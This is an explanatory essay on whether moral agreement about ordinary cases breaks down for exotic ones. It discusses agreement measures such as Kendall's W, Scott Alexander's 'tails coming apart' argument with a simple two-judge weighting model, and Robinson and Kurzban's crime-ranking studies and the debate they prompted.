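# Do people who agree on ordinary moral cases disagree more on exotic ones?

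## What the question asks and how moral agreement is measured

Moral psychologists mostly describe a short case and ask people for a verdict. Many of the cases are ordinary, such as one in which a man borrows money from a friend, promises to return it on Friday and spends it on concert tickets. Others are exotic. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) trace the most famous one to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined a runaway tram whose driver must steer onto either a track where five men are working or a track where one man is.

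Suppose two people both blame the borrower, and agree on a thousand other matters of that kind. The hypothesis is that this does little to predict whether they will also agree on exotic cases, such as the tram, or what anyone owes to artificial minds or to people who might live in ten thousand years. One reason to expect this is the claim that moral systems that agree about everyday conduct diverge in extreme cases. Whether the hypothesis holds depends a good deal on how "exotic" and "agreement" are defined, and people use both words loosely.

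### What makes a case exotic

The tram case differs from the unpaid loan in several ways. Hardly anyone has encountered a situation like it. Two considerations conflict, since the driver can spare the five only by steering at someone else. The driver also knows for certain that the men cannot jump clear, and people rarely have such certainty in real life. Other exotic cases involve numbers far outside anyone's experience. Any of these features might divide people, and each can occur without the others.

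An ordinary moral case is one of a kind that the people judging it have often met or heard of. An exotic case is far from their experience, whether or not it is hard. Both definitions depend on who is judging, so choosing which of two patients gets the last ventilator is exotic for most people but ordinary for some intensive-care doctors. The psychologist Joshua Greene, in a 2014 definition quoted in the lecture notes *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, calls a problem unfamiliar if it is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". The word "inadequate" suggests that people will judge such problems badly, which a definition based only on exposure leaves open.

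Whether people disagree more about exotic cases should be left open, because strange cases can be easy to judge. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, a review of a book by the philosopher Edouard Machery, Cappelen points out that nobody has met an orange elephant, yet everyone can judge whether one is running. Machery, who holds that unusual cases make for unreliable judgments, had already answered that the color is not relevant, and that a lie is a lie even in the world of *Game of Thrones*. Cappelen replies that the color becomes relevant when someone asks how many of the elephants in the room are orange, and that this question is still easy.

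Machery's answer does offer a useful test, which is to look at the part of the case that determines the verdict. For a theft on Mars, that part is mostly the theft, not the location. The lecture notes apply this test to the footbridge case, in which dropping one person onto the track is the only way to stop a trolley from killing five. The scene is bizarre, but most people know what it is to use someone, to betray trust, or to have no good option. The case may still be unfamiliar, since familiar parts may combine into something new.

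A case can involve moral conflict without being exotic. In a conflict case, moral considerations that usually point the same way point in opposite ways. Violence against a bystander nearly always does more harm than good in daily life, for example, but in the footbridge case it saves more lives than it takes. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Some concern whether to look after a relative's child or report suspected wrongdoing, and one poster had not told a partner about being a millionaire. Abortion, which Bauman and colleagues use as a realistic contrast to trolley problems, is the clearest example. Nearly everyone has heard the question argued, yet it remains bitterly contested, so public disagreement about a case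 doesn't show that the case is exotic.

| | Considerations point the same way | Considerations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Spending a friend's loan on concert tickets | Reporting a friend's suspected wrongdoing; abortion |
| **Exotic** | Steering an asteroid into a city to win a bet | Steering the tram at one man to spare five |

A fair test of the hypothesis compares cases within a column. The unpaid loan and the tram differ in both strangeness and conflict, so comparing them cannot show which one caused the disagreement.

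Extreme quantities complicate the comparison further. Would it be right to let one person die to spare a billion people a mild headache? Death and headaches are familiar, and so is weighing a large harm to one person against small harms to many, so only the number is unusual. If people disagree about this question, the cause may be that they have little sense of how large a billion is.

Trolley problems also guarantee outcomes that people may not believe. Bauman and colleagues use the term mundane realism for how closely the events in a study resemble those of everyday life, and they think trolley problems have little of it. In their classrooms, people doubt that a man's body could stop a train, ask whether the workers really have nowhere to go, and dispute that anyone could be certain of all this in time to act. Such doubts can produce disagreement that has nothing to do with morals. For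 example, two people could reach opposite verdicts even though both hold that killing one person is right whenever it can be expected to save more than one. One accepts that the falling man will stop the trolley, expects five lives to be saved, and approves. The other privately gives the plan a one in ten chance of working, expects it to save half a life on average, and disapproves.

Bauman and colleagues object to the setting but not to the trade-off itself, which they suggest posing through scarce medical resources, layoffs or product safety. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, defends the odd settings on the grounds that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences build theories with exotic and unfamiliar stimuli, and he thinks trolley problems reveal the hidden structure of moral intuitions. They may do so, but they are a poor way to test whether strangeness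 itself increases disagreement, because they also differ from ordinary cases in many other ways.

To classify a case as ordinary or exotic, researchers have to establish how often people meet it without looking at how they judge it. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, define the "core" of criminal wrongdoing as whatever draws high agreement across demographic groups. This suits their purpose of telling legal reformers which views will be hard to shift, but if "ordinary" were defined the same way here, the hypothesis would be true by definition.

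### Counting verdicts

The simplest measure of agreement is the majority share, the percentage of people who give the more common answer. Chen and colleagues use the minority's share, which they call controversy. It ranges from 0 for full consensus to 0.5 for an even split.

The disagreement rate expresses the same information as the chance that two people drawn at random give different verdicts. If a share p says yes, the chance that the first person says yes and the second says no is p(1−p). The reverse order has the same chance, so the rate is 2p(1−p). It cannot exceed 50%, and it changes slowly near an even split and faster near unanimity. Going from an even split to 60% in favor lowers it only from 50% to 48%, while going from 90% to 99% lowers it from 18% to about 2%. Chen and colleagues use "disagreement rate" differently, to mean the share of the community that opposes one particular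 person's verdict. When opinion splits 70 to 30, that share is 30% for someone in the majority and 70% for someone in the minority. Its average over everyone is 42%, which equals 2p(1−p).

Both measures leave out how sure people are. Two cases can each split 70 to 30 even if most people are unsure about one and confident about the other. Chen and colleagues therefore record certainty separately, as the proportion of confident comments on each side.

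Both measures also depend on how many answers people can choose from. Users of the Reddit forum can blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, and Chen and colleagues merge these four labels into two, according to whether the poster is to blame. Merging labels can hide much of the disagreement. Suppose 40% of people blame only the poster, 40% blame everyone and 20% blame only the other party. With the merged labels, 80% blame the poster and the disagreement rate is 32%. If the three answers are counted separately, the chance that two people match is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04, or 36%, so the disagreement rate is 64%, twice as high.

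### Ratings and rankings

Researchers often ask for a rating instead, say from 1 (perfectly fine) to 7 (terribly wrong), and report the spread, usually as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Ratings capture differences of degree that a yes-or-no question misses, but their spread can mislead. If five of ten people rate a case 3 and the other five rate it 5, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. Both figures are the same if six people answer 4 and the others answer 2, 3, 5 and 6, even though the first group is split into two opposing camps and most of the second group chose the midpoint. The spread can also be wide when everyone thinks an act is wrong, if their ratings run from 5 to 7.

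Measured disagreement also depends on the response scale. *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) uses psychologists' distinction between category scales, which have fixed ends and verbal labels, and magnitude scales, such as money. Two jurors equally outraged at a company might award $100,000 and $10 million because nobody has told them how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth. The spread of jurors' awards therefore reflects differences in how they convert outrage into dollars, as well as any moral disagreement.

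Rankings avoid this by asking only for an order. The usual measure of how far several rankings match is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. With m judges and n cases,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

S is calculated by adding up the ranks each case receives, squaring each total's distance from the average total, and summing the squares. If the judges agree, some cases receive low ranks from everyone and others receive high ones, so the totals are far apart and S is large.

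Suppose three people rank four offenses from least to most serious: taking a pen from the office, shoplifting a coat, burgling a house and robbing someone at gunpoint. Two of them give the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4. The third thinks burglary is worse than robbery and gives 1, 2, 4, 3. The rank totals are 3, 6, 10 and 11, and their average is 7.5. The totals differ from the average by −4.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the squares of these differences sum to S = 41. The top of the formula is 12 × 41 = 492 and the bottom is 9 × 60 = 540, so W = 492/540, or 0.91. If all three people had agreed, S would have been 45 and W would have been 1. When a judge considers two cases equally bad, each gets the average of the ranks they would have filled, and a correction to the bottom of the formula accounts for the tie.

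A W of 0.91 here indicates near-unanimity, but lower values need more care. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relationship as W = ((m − 1)r + 1)/m, where m is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of rankings. If two judges' rankings are unrelated, r is 0 but W is still 0.5. For ten unrelated judges, W is about 0.1. A W of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of agreement between two judges, but it indicates a fair amount of agreement among fifty. Very low values can also describe two very different situations. If a hundred people rank the cases at random, W will be close to 0. If fifty rank them in one order and fifty in exactly the reverse order, every case gets the same total and W is 0, even though the people within each group agree perfectly.

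W also depends on which cases are on the list. Stealing a pen and committing armed robbery are easy to rank, unlike four burglaries that differ only in what the burglar took. A researcher who picks cases that differ widely in seriousness will therefore get a high W even from people who would disagree about closely matched ones.

### Sharing an order without sharing verdicts

Two groups can rank offenses identically and still disagree on every yes-or-no verdict about them. Suppose a lenient group sets prison terms of 1, 2, 4 and 8 months for four offenses, and a harsh group sets terms of 10, 20, 40 and 80 months for the same four. Their rankings are identical, so W is 1. But if both groups are asked whether each offense deserves more than nine months, the lenient group says no to all four and the harsh group says yes to all four.

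This can happen because a verdict depends on both where a case ranks and where the judge draws the line, and W measures only agreement on the ranking. Ordinary correlation doesn't measure where the line falls either, and it is also perfect in this example. AgreeStat, in a handbook chapter on how consistently raters judge, cautions that a high correlation does not imply high agreement. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* calls the gap between a tough judge's average sentence and a lenient judge's "level noise".

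Conversely, a hundred people may all call the four offenses wrong, which gives a disagreement rate of zero, but rank them in no common order.

This distinction often matters in arguments about crime and punishment. *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions*, part of a law-review exchange, lists what counts as a crime, how bad different crimes are and what punishment each deserves as separate matters on which intuitions may differ. Robinson and colleagues explicitly claim agreement only about relative blameworthiness, not about the absolute amount of punishment. In their work, "people agree about crime" therefore does not mean that people agree on verdicts.

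### Between people, between countries and within one person

Disagreement between countries is easy to confuse with disagreement between individuals. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 60% in another approve of some act, a difference of 20 points. Two people from the first country disagree 32% of the time, and two from the second disagree 48% of the time. One person from each country disagree 44% of the time, which is less often than two people from the second. Most of the disagreement in this example is within the countries. If both countries were evenly split, their averages would be identical, but individuals would disagree as often as a yes-or-no question allows.

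A person can also judge the same case differently on different occasions, such as when tired on Monday and rested on Tuesday. The Next Big Idea Club summary calls this occasion noise. It can look like disagreement between people. Suppose everyone leans the same way on a case, but each person gives the opposite answer one time in ten. A single survey will show 90% on one side and a disagreement rate of 18%, just as it would if a fixed tenth of the population really held the opposite view.

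People may have no settled view on exotic cases, so apparent disagreement about them could be wavering. To distinguish wavering from sincere dissent, a researcher has to ask the same people about the same case again. Waverers will contradict their earlier answers 18% of the time, while sincere dissenters will not contradict theirs at all. The question should take the same form both times. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) proposes that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments in the moment, relative to the task, so someone who first picks an option and later rates it may change sides because the question changed.

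## The argument that agreement should fail away from familiar cases

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Alexander argues that people learn moral concepts from shared examples that fit several different rules. Two people can learn different rules without noticing, because the rules give the same answers in cases like the examples. They discover the difference only when they meet a case that the examples don't cover.

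### Why the best servers are not the best players

Alexander takes his title from *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. Lewis asked why the players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best tennis players of their time, even though a faster serve helps a player win. One answer is that a helpful trait can do harm in excess, as when a very tall basketball player loses agility. Lewis thought this was common but doubted that it could explain a pattern found almost everywhere.

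He offers a simpler explanation. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Among ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, probably none is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. But for every ten people that intelligent, there are around 500 who are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about eleven of those should also be two above average in conscientiousness. Each of those eleven has a combined score of five, while a typical member of the most intelligent ten has four, so the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

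The richest person is still very clever, though. Lewis's result is about who ranks first, so on its own it predicts only mild disagreement. If some people judge strength by grip and others by arm strength, they may disagree about who is strongest, but each group will still think the other's choice is very strong.

### From happiness to morality

Alexander applies the idea to the meanings of words, starting with happiness. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But which countries rank as happiest depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are.

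Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happiness" from pairs like that one. The millionaire has both satisfaction and good cheer and the prisoner has neither, so the examples don't show her which of the two happiness consists in. If she is later asked to compare a satisfied but seldom cheerful Finn with a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she will still have an opinion, probably because of some accident in how she learned the word. Alexander describes two such learners, Mr. Red and Ms. Green. Mr. Red gives Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while Ms. Green gives Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. Both put Costa Rica above North Korea. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean different things by it. They can't settle the matter by averaging satisfaction and cheerfulness, because nobody knows how to measure them in the same units.

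Alexander admits he doesn't know how children really learn words. His argument doesn't need an account of that, because any limited set of examples fits more than one rule, however people learn from it.

He thinks moral systems are related in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all hold that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. A moral system is plausible partly because it gives these answers, so any system that people take seriously will give them. Alexander calls the familiar cases, where the systems agree, Mediocristan and the cases beyond them Extremistan, terms he borrows from Nassim Taleb. In Extremistan, he suggests, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a believer would have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

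Alexander notes that this is no longer much like grip and arm strength, because the believer would see a universe of drugged rats as an abomination rather than a second choice. He therefore uses a different comparison, the transit map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

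Lewis's champions and Alexander's trains are very different pictures of disagreement. A small model shows what decides between them.

### Two judges with different weights

Suppose options differ in only two ways that matter morally: how much suffering they prevent (A) and how well they respect people's rights (B). Ana and Ben care about both, but Ana cares more about A and scores an option as A + 0.5B, while Ben cares more about B and scores it as 0.5A + B.

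If one option is better on both features, Ana and Ben both prefer it. They can disagree only in a conflict case, where one option is better on A and the other on B, and only if the two differences are fairly close in size. Suppose the first option is ahead by 3 on A and behind by 2 on B. Ana prefers it by 3 − 1 = 2, while Ben prefers the other by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the first option's lead on A were 5, both would prefer it. In general, they disagree when the gain on one feature is between half and twice the loss on the other.

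How often this happens depends on how the features vary together. Let A and B be jointly normal across the available options, each with variance 1, and with correlation r. For two options picked at random, let a and b be the differences between them in A and in B. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation r. Each has variance 2, but the factor of 2 cancels later, so we can treat the variance as 1 for simplicity.

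Ana prefers the first option when a + 0.5b is positive, and Ben does when 0.5a + b is positive. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The variance of Ana's margin is 1 + 0.25 + r, or 1.25 + r. Ben's is the same by symmetry.
2. Multiplying the two margins gives 0.5a² + 1.25ab + 0.5b². Since a² and b² average 1 and ab averages r, the covariance is 1 + 1.25r.
3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the margins, c = (1 + 1.25r)/(1.25 + r).

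Ana and Ben disagree when their margins have opposite signs. For two normal quantities with correlation c, the chance of this is arccos(c)/π, which is called Sheppard's formula. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove it with angles. A random arrow in the plane is equally likely to point in any direction. Ana's margin is positive if the arrow falls on one side of a line through the center, and Ben's is positive if it falls on one side of a second line through the center, at an angle of arccos(c) to the first. The signs differ if the arrow lands in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up 2 arccos(c) of the full 2π.

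| Correlation between the features (r) | Correlation between the judges' margins (c) | Chance that they rank two options oppositely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.9 | −0.36 | 62% |

Ana and Ben each keep the same values in every row, and only the options change. When preventing suffering and respecting rights nearly always go together, the two judges seem to share a single morality. When the two features are unrelated, they still agree four times in five. They disagree in most cases only when options that do better on one feature usually do worse on the other.

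### Strangeness and size

In this model, Ana and Ben disagree about an exotic case only if it separates features that usually go together. Novelty alone does not make them disagree. A theft on Mars is new to everyone, but if it causes suffering and violates rights as thefts on Earth do, they will both condemn it.

A larger case doesn't make disagreement more likely either. If both features of both options become a thousand times larger, both margins do too, and neither changes sign. Disagreement does matter more, because whoever loses the argument misses out on a thousand times as much. Larger differences in one feature can even make disagreement less likely. If r is 0 and options vary ten times as much in A as in B, the chance of disagreement falls from 20% to about 5%, because A usually determines both judges' choices.

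These results depend on the fixed weights. Someone might hold that violating rights is wrong unless at least a million lives are at stake, so scaling up a case can reverse their verdict. Two people who set different limits would agree about small and enormous cases but disagree in between.

### Searching for the best option

People usually compare the few options they happen to have. Someone with great power could instead search for the option that scores highest. If the search uses Ana's score, which equals Ben's score plus half of (A − B), an option can score highest because Ben would also like it or because it has far more A than B. The higher the winning score, the larger the gap between A and B is likely to be.

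If the options keep the same normal distribution, Ben has little to fear. An option four standard deviations above the mean for Ana is, on average, 4c standard deviations above the mean for Ben. That comes to 3.98 when r is 0.95 and 3.2 when r is 0. It is negative only when r is below −0.8.

The search does make the final choice harder to agree on. Ana's scores for the 1% of options she likes best are close together, so those options differ mainly in their mix of A and B. The chance that she and Ben rank two of them oppositely is about 14% when r is 0.95, up from 3%, and nearly 40% when r is 0. A commenter on Lewis's post describes a related effect called Berkson's paradox. In a scatter plot of two positively correlated traits, the points in the top corner can show a negative correlation. The commenter gives the example of college entrance tests, where math and verbal scores are positively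 correlated in the population but can be negatively correlated within one college, because it admits people with similar totals.

Searches can also reach new kinds of options, for which the old correlation no longer holds. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) calls this worry "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two goals may be correlated across a small set of possibilities but not across a much larger one, so that the best possible outcome for one goal is no better than a random outcome for the other. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and says that people who use it need to explain when and why the correlation fails.

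The answer depends partly on how common extreme values are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on optimizing a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If very large values are more common in the goal than in the error, optimizing the proxy stays useful. As very large errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. If Ana's score is the proxy and Ben's is the goal, the error is half of A − B. So Ben should worry about a search that can find options with extraordinary amounts of A and very little B.

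Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect agreement to fail in unfamiliar cases. Some people think a good life consists of pleasure and others think it consists of satisfied preferences, but both groups want better health because it serves either goal. Once everyone is healthy, the remaining improvements are more specific to each view. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

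Ana and Ben can diverge like the lines on Alexander's transit map, even with only a modest difference in their weights. Suppose all the improvements that raise both features are used up, and each extra unit of A now requires giving up one unit of B. Each such trade is half a point better by Ana's weights and half a point worse by Ben's. Ana will keep trading for as long as she can, and Ben would trade just as eagerly in the other direction.

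### Whether the features go together in ordinary life

The blogger Alexey Guzey disputes the first premise in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*. He argues that positive emotion and meaning already diverge in ordinary lives, and quotes a company founder who finds the work both crushing and thrilling. Veterans who both hated and loved war have no obvious place on the diagram. Guzey then draws several scatter plots, each with a different correlation, and concludes that people will pick whichever examples suit their story.

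This complaint is fair because Alexander measures nothing. If r is already low in daily life, people should often disagree there too, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that they do in politics. The model supports Alexander only if moral considerations usually agree in ordinary cases and conflict more often in exotic ones. Both are empirical claims.

Guzey also objected that some moral views don't fit on a numerical scale. A believer might hold that no amount of good can make up for an eternal sin. He later withdrew this objection, and the model can accommodate such views anyway. Suppose one judge looks only at A, using B to break ties, and another does the reverse. They disagree whenever a and b have opposite signs, which happens 10% of the time when r is 0.95, 50% when r is 0 and 86% when r is −0.9. Judges who refuse to trade the features off disagree more often than judges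 who weigh both, but in both cases disagreement rises as r falls.

People may also agree on ordinary cases because of pressure to conform, which the model leaves out. Forethought notes that people who express unusual moral views risk condemnation and find it harder to cooperate with others, and that this pressure can eventually change what they believe. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. On a question nobody has discussed, there is no accepted view to conform to. If that is why exotic cases divide people, novelty matters after all, and disagreement should shrink as people discuss a case more, even if the case stays the same.

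### If there is a correct answer

Alexander thinks the problem arises only for subjectivists like himself, who take ethics to depend on people's own conception of morality. He says ethical naturalists, who believe that moral words refer to real features of the world, can "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

The hypothesis is about whether people agree, so it can hold even if that reply is correct about what is right. If the correct score is A + B, Ana and Ben are both slightly mistaken, but they still disagree exactly as often. A realist could even explain the pattern by saying that people recognize right action through several clues, and that their errors show up when the clues conflict.

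Realism matters more for whether the disagreement would last. If there are moral facts, careful thought might lead people to the same conclusions. Forethought considers this more likely under realism than under subjectivism, but warns that the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, so that they might not act on it. Subjectivists have less reason to expect convergence. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Small differences between their views could lead to large disagreements in exotic cases, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

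Carlsmith gives an example of how small the initial difference can be. Classical utilitarians often think much like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and even read the same blogs. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would aim for an empty one.

### Whether morality is meant for strange worlds

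Another reply is that nobody should expect moral rules to work everywhere. A commenter on Alexander's essay declines to answer when both outcomes of an extreme thought experiment are repugnant, and doubts that anyone else can answer well. On this view, people built their moral code gradually for a predictable world, "no morality is world-independent", and it is sensible to stay out of Extremistan. Some philosophers also doubt that judgments about bizarre cases are worth much.

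This agrees with Alexander's prediction about what people will say. It is also difficult advice to follow, because what counts as familiar changes over time. Another commenter observes that factory farming and technologies that directly produce pleasure now raise real moral questions that nobody faced a few hundred years ago. Once a technology exists, people have to permit or forbid it, so they can't refuse to judge it as they could a thought experiment.

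### One person in two minds

Each judge so far has had a settled rule, but Alexander doubts that he has one. His intuition is to follow both the Red Line and the Green Line, which is easy while they share a track. After they split at West Oakland, every choice takes him far from one of them, and both destinations seem awful. He feels this way about utilitarianism, which he thinks works well while creating and destroying people is hard. If that became easy, one version would require as many people as possible and another would require none, and he finds both outcomes repugnant.

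One reader objected that someone with no real moral system would be indifferent to both outcomes instead of recoiling from them. Another answered that an immediate reaction is not a considered judgment. A person can recoil from both outcomes and, after much thought, still have no view about which is worse. If pressed, that person might give different answers on different days, depending on details that seem irrelevant. A single survey could not distinguish this wavering from settled disagreement between people.

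## Ranking crimes: high agreement on theft and violence, less beyond them

*Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) challenged the common view among legal scholars that people's ideas of deserved punishment are vague and differ widely. People asked to rank crimes of theft, violence and deception gave very similar rankings, but they disagreed much more when ranking publicly controversial crimes.

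### Twenty-four cards

In the first study, participants ranked 24 short scenarios by how much punishment each offender deserved. The offenses included theft, fraud, burglary, rape, murder and torture, and some scenarios involved self-defense, duress, a mistake or mental illness. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95. Robinson adds in *Criminal Law's Core Principles* (2021) that participants agreed on 96% of all pairwise judgments. If that means 96% of the choices matched the majority's, two randomly chosen people would order a pair of crimes differently at most about 8% of the time, on average.

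The sample was fairly narrow, since 91% of participants were white and 94% had at least a four-year college degree. In *The Disutility of Injustice*, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) gave 12 of the scenarios to a broader sample of 317 adults from across the United States. W was 0.86, lower than before but still high. Robinson also cites a 1976 study by Graeme Newman in which 2,360 people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated serious offenses, and the order was broadly similar across countries.

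People could agree on the order without agreeing on what should be a crime. In one deliberately borderline scenario, someone takes food away from an all-you-can-eat buffet, against the rules. Robinson and colleagues report that participants disagreed about whether this deserved criminal liability, yet nearly all ranked it in about the same place.

### How widely spaced crimes raise W

*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares a W of 0.95 with results from other tasks to show how unusual it is. People judging the relative brightness of groups of spots also reached 0.95. Travel magazine readers ranking eight destinations reached only 0.52, and economists ranking journals by quality reached 0.396 for the top ten and 0.095 for the top twenty. Jones and colleagues find it puzzling that people agree about blame as closely as they do about brightness.

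The comparison shows less than it seems to, because W also rises when the items on the list are further apart. W is the share of the total variation in ranks that comes from differences between the items' average ranks. The rest comes from people ranking the same item differently.

Suppose each person's view of how serious a crime is consists of a value that everyone shares plus a personal quirk, and both are normally distributed. With many judges and a long list of crimes, W depends on how widely the shared values are spread compared with the quirks:

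| Spread of the shared values, relative to the quirks | W |
|---|---|
| Four times as wide | 0.93 |
| Equally wide | 0.48 |
| One third as wide | 0.10 |

The judges are equally quirky in every row. A researcher could lower their agreement from the level in the brightness task to the level among the economists just by choosing crimes closer together in seriousness.

Robinson and Kurzban's crimes differed widely in seriousness. The 12 that the national sample ranked range from taking an umbrella by mistake to shooting a victim from ambush, and hardly anyone will rank those two in the wrong order. The top twenty economics journals are presumably all good, and so closer together in quality. Still, a wider range doesn't guarantee a higher W, since the economists agreed less about the top twenty than about the top ten.

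Jones and colleagues quote a list that is harder to rank, which the legal scholar David Dolinko proposed in 1992 to show that crimes have no single order of seriousness. It includes attempted burglary, insider trading, killing someone through careless driving, bribing a mine safety inspector, possessing an ounce of cocaine, and burning a cross outside the home of black people who have just moved into an all-white area. These crimes differ more in kind than in degree, so we can't infer how people would rank them from a high W for theft and violence.

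### Contested crimes

Robinson and Kurzban's second study used 12 scenarios on topics such as drunk driving, drugs, date rape, prostitution, late-term abortion and bestiality. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, notes that participants disagreed both about the order of these crimes and about how they compared with the traditional ones. Robinson and colleagues describe a continuum with a small "core" of near-unanimity at its center, where agreement "breaks down" as one adds other offenses or factors.

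Participants disagreed partly about whether the act should be a crime at all. For bestiality, 42.2% assigned no liability, compared with 23.4% for prostitution and 21.9% for marijuana use, although all three were crimes under the law of the time. These figures correspond to disagreement rates of 49%, 36% and 34%.

The national study allows a more direct comparison, because the same 317 people ranked both kinds of case. After the 12 core scenarios, they ranked 12 more based on real prosecutions in which American courts had imposed severe sentences. One man had cocaine in the trunk of his car. Another had sex with a girl he reasonably believed to be of age. A third took part in a burglary during which his accomplice killed someone, which made him guilty of murder too under the law. Robinson and colleagues found a W of 0.52 for these cases, compared with 0.86 for the core scenarios.

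Could spacing explain the difference? The contested cases were closer together. On the combined list of 24, their average ranks ran from 5.8 to 18.8, while those of the core cases ran from 2.2 to 23.3. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

1. The average ranks of the core cases have a variance of about 41. If that is 86% of the total variation, differences between people add about 7.
2. The average ranks of the contested cases have a variance of about 22. If people had differed no more about these cases than about the core, W would have been 22/(22 + 7), or about 0.76.
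3. To bring W down to 0.52, differences between people have to add about 20, nearly three times as much as in the core.

Spacing therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the fall. Its real share is probably smaller, because the narrow spacing is partly a result of disagreement, which pulls average ranks closer together. The order of the task may also have contributed, since everyone ranked the core cases first and then had to fit the contested ones into a list that was already half full.

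Overall, participants ranked a mother who drowned her children to save them from hell slightly below a person whose pit bulls accidentally mauled someone to death, yet they gave her a longer average sentence (26.3 years against 20.6). The software did not let anyone give a longer sentence to a case they had ranked lower, so this reversal could happen only if participants disagreed about which case was worse.

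The model of Ana and Ben in the previous section would predict this. Harm and guilt usually go together in crime, but the mother did terrible harm while severely ill, so people who weigh the two differently will rank her case differently. The burglar whose accomplice killed someone is a similar case. Other disputes need a different explanation. People who argue about marijuana, for example, often disagree about whether it is wrong at all.

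### Was the core chosen because people agree about it?

In 2010 the legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argued in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* that this line of research ignored evidence of deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Their opening example was a person who can reach a best friend's wedding only by stealing a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger. Americans tended to focus on the passenger's property, while Indians tended to focus on what friends owe each other.

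Robinson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that people agree about every theft. Americans and Indians both think that taking the ticket needs a justification, but they differ over whether a wedding provides one. In one of Robinson and colleagues' own scenarios, a thief steals a clock radio from a car, and people agree closely on how serious that is. They said agreement would fall if the thief took the ashes of the owner's father instead, because people value such ashes very differently.

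They had chosen the clock radio for this reason. They built the 24 scenarios only from principles they already believed nearly everyone shared, for example that injuring a person is worse than damaging property, and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. For deception, they used a store clerk who shortchanges a customer, since almost everyone expects correct change.

Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, took this as confirmation of their main point, that such a method leaves out the parts of murder, rape and theft that people fight about. Americans are bitterly divided over whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer, and whether a man who keeps going after a woman has repeatedly and emphatically objected is a rapist. They also dispute whether squatters have property rights. Braman and colleagues argue that a core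 without these questions cannot be used to predict what people will condemn in real disputes, and gives no reason to resist legal reform.

Robinson and colleagues answer that they define the core by agreement, so disagreement outside it is no objection. They were surprised that such a core exists at all, because the common wisdom was that people agreed on nothing about individual cases. They also challenge their critics to produce equally high agreement using the contested crimes, and predict that this will be impossible.

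The finding is informative even though the scenarios were selected, because people can accept every principle on the list and still disagree about cases in which the principles conflict. For example, the pit bull attack killed someone by accident, while another offender deliberately clubbed a victim during a robbery, so the attack did more harm but the robber had the worse intention. A very high W suggests that people share some sense of how to weigh harm against intention, as well as the principles themselves.

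The core is more doubtful as a basis for predictions. Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Intuitions of Punishment*, predict high agreement about physical harm, takings of property and deception in exchanges, and say they will be wrong if it doesn't appear. They complain that their critics predict only that people will agree about some things and disagree about others, which no evidence could refute. But some disputed cases fall within these categories, such as a killing by a battered wife (physical harm) and the theft of a father's ashes (a taking of property). If every disputed case is excluded from the core, Jones and Kurzban's prediction can't fail either. It can be tested only if someone fixes the list of core cases before finding out what people think of them.

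For the same reason, the core is a poor sample of ordinary moral life. People would almost certainly agree less about trolley problems than about the core, but a fair comparison would also include thefts of ashes and bus tickets, if those are common enough to count as ordinary.

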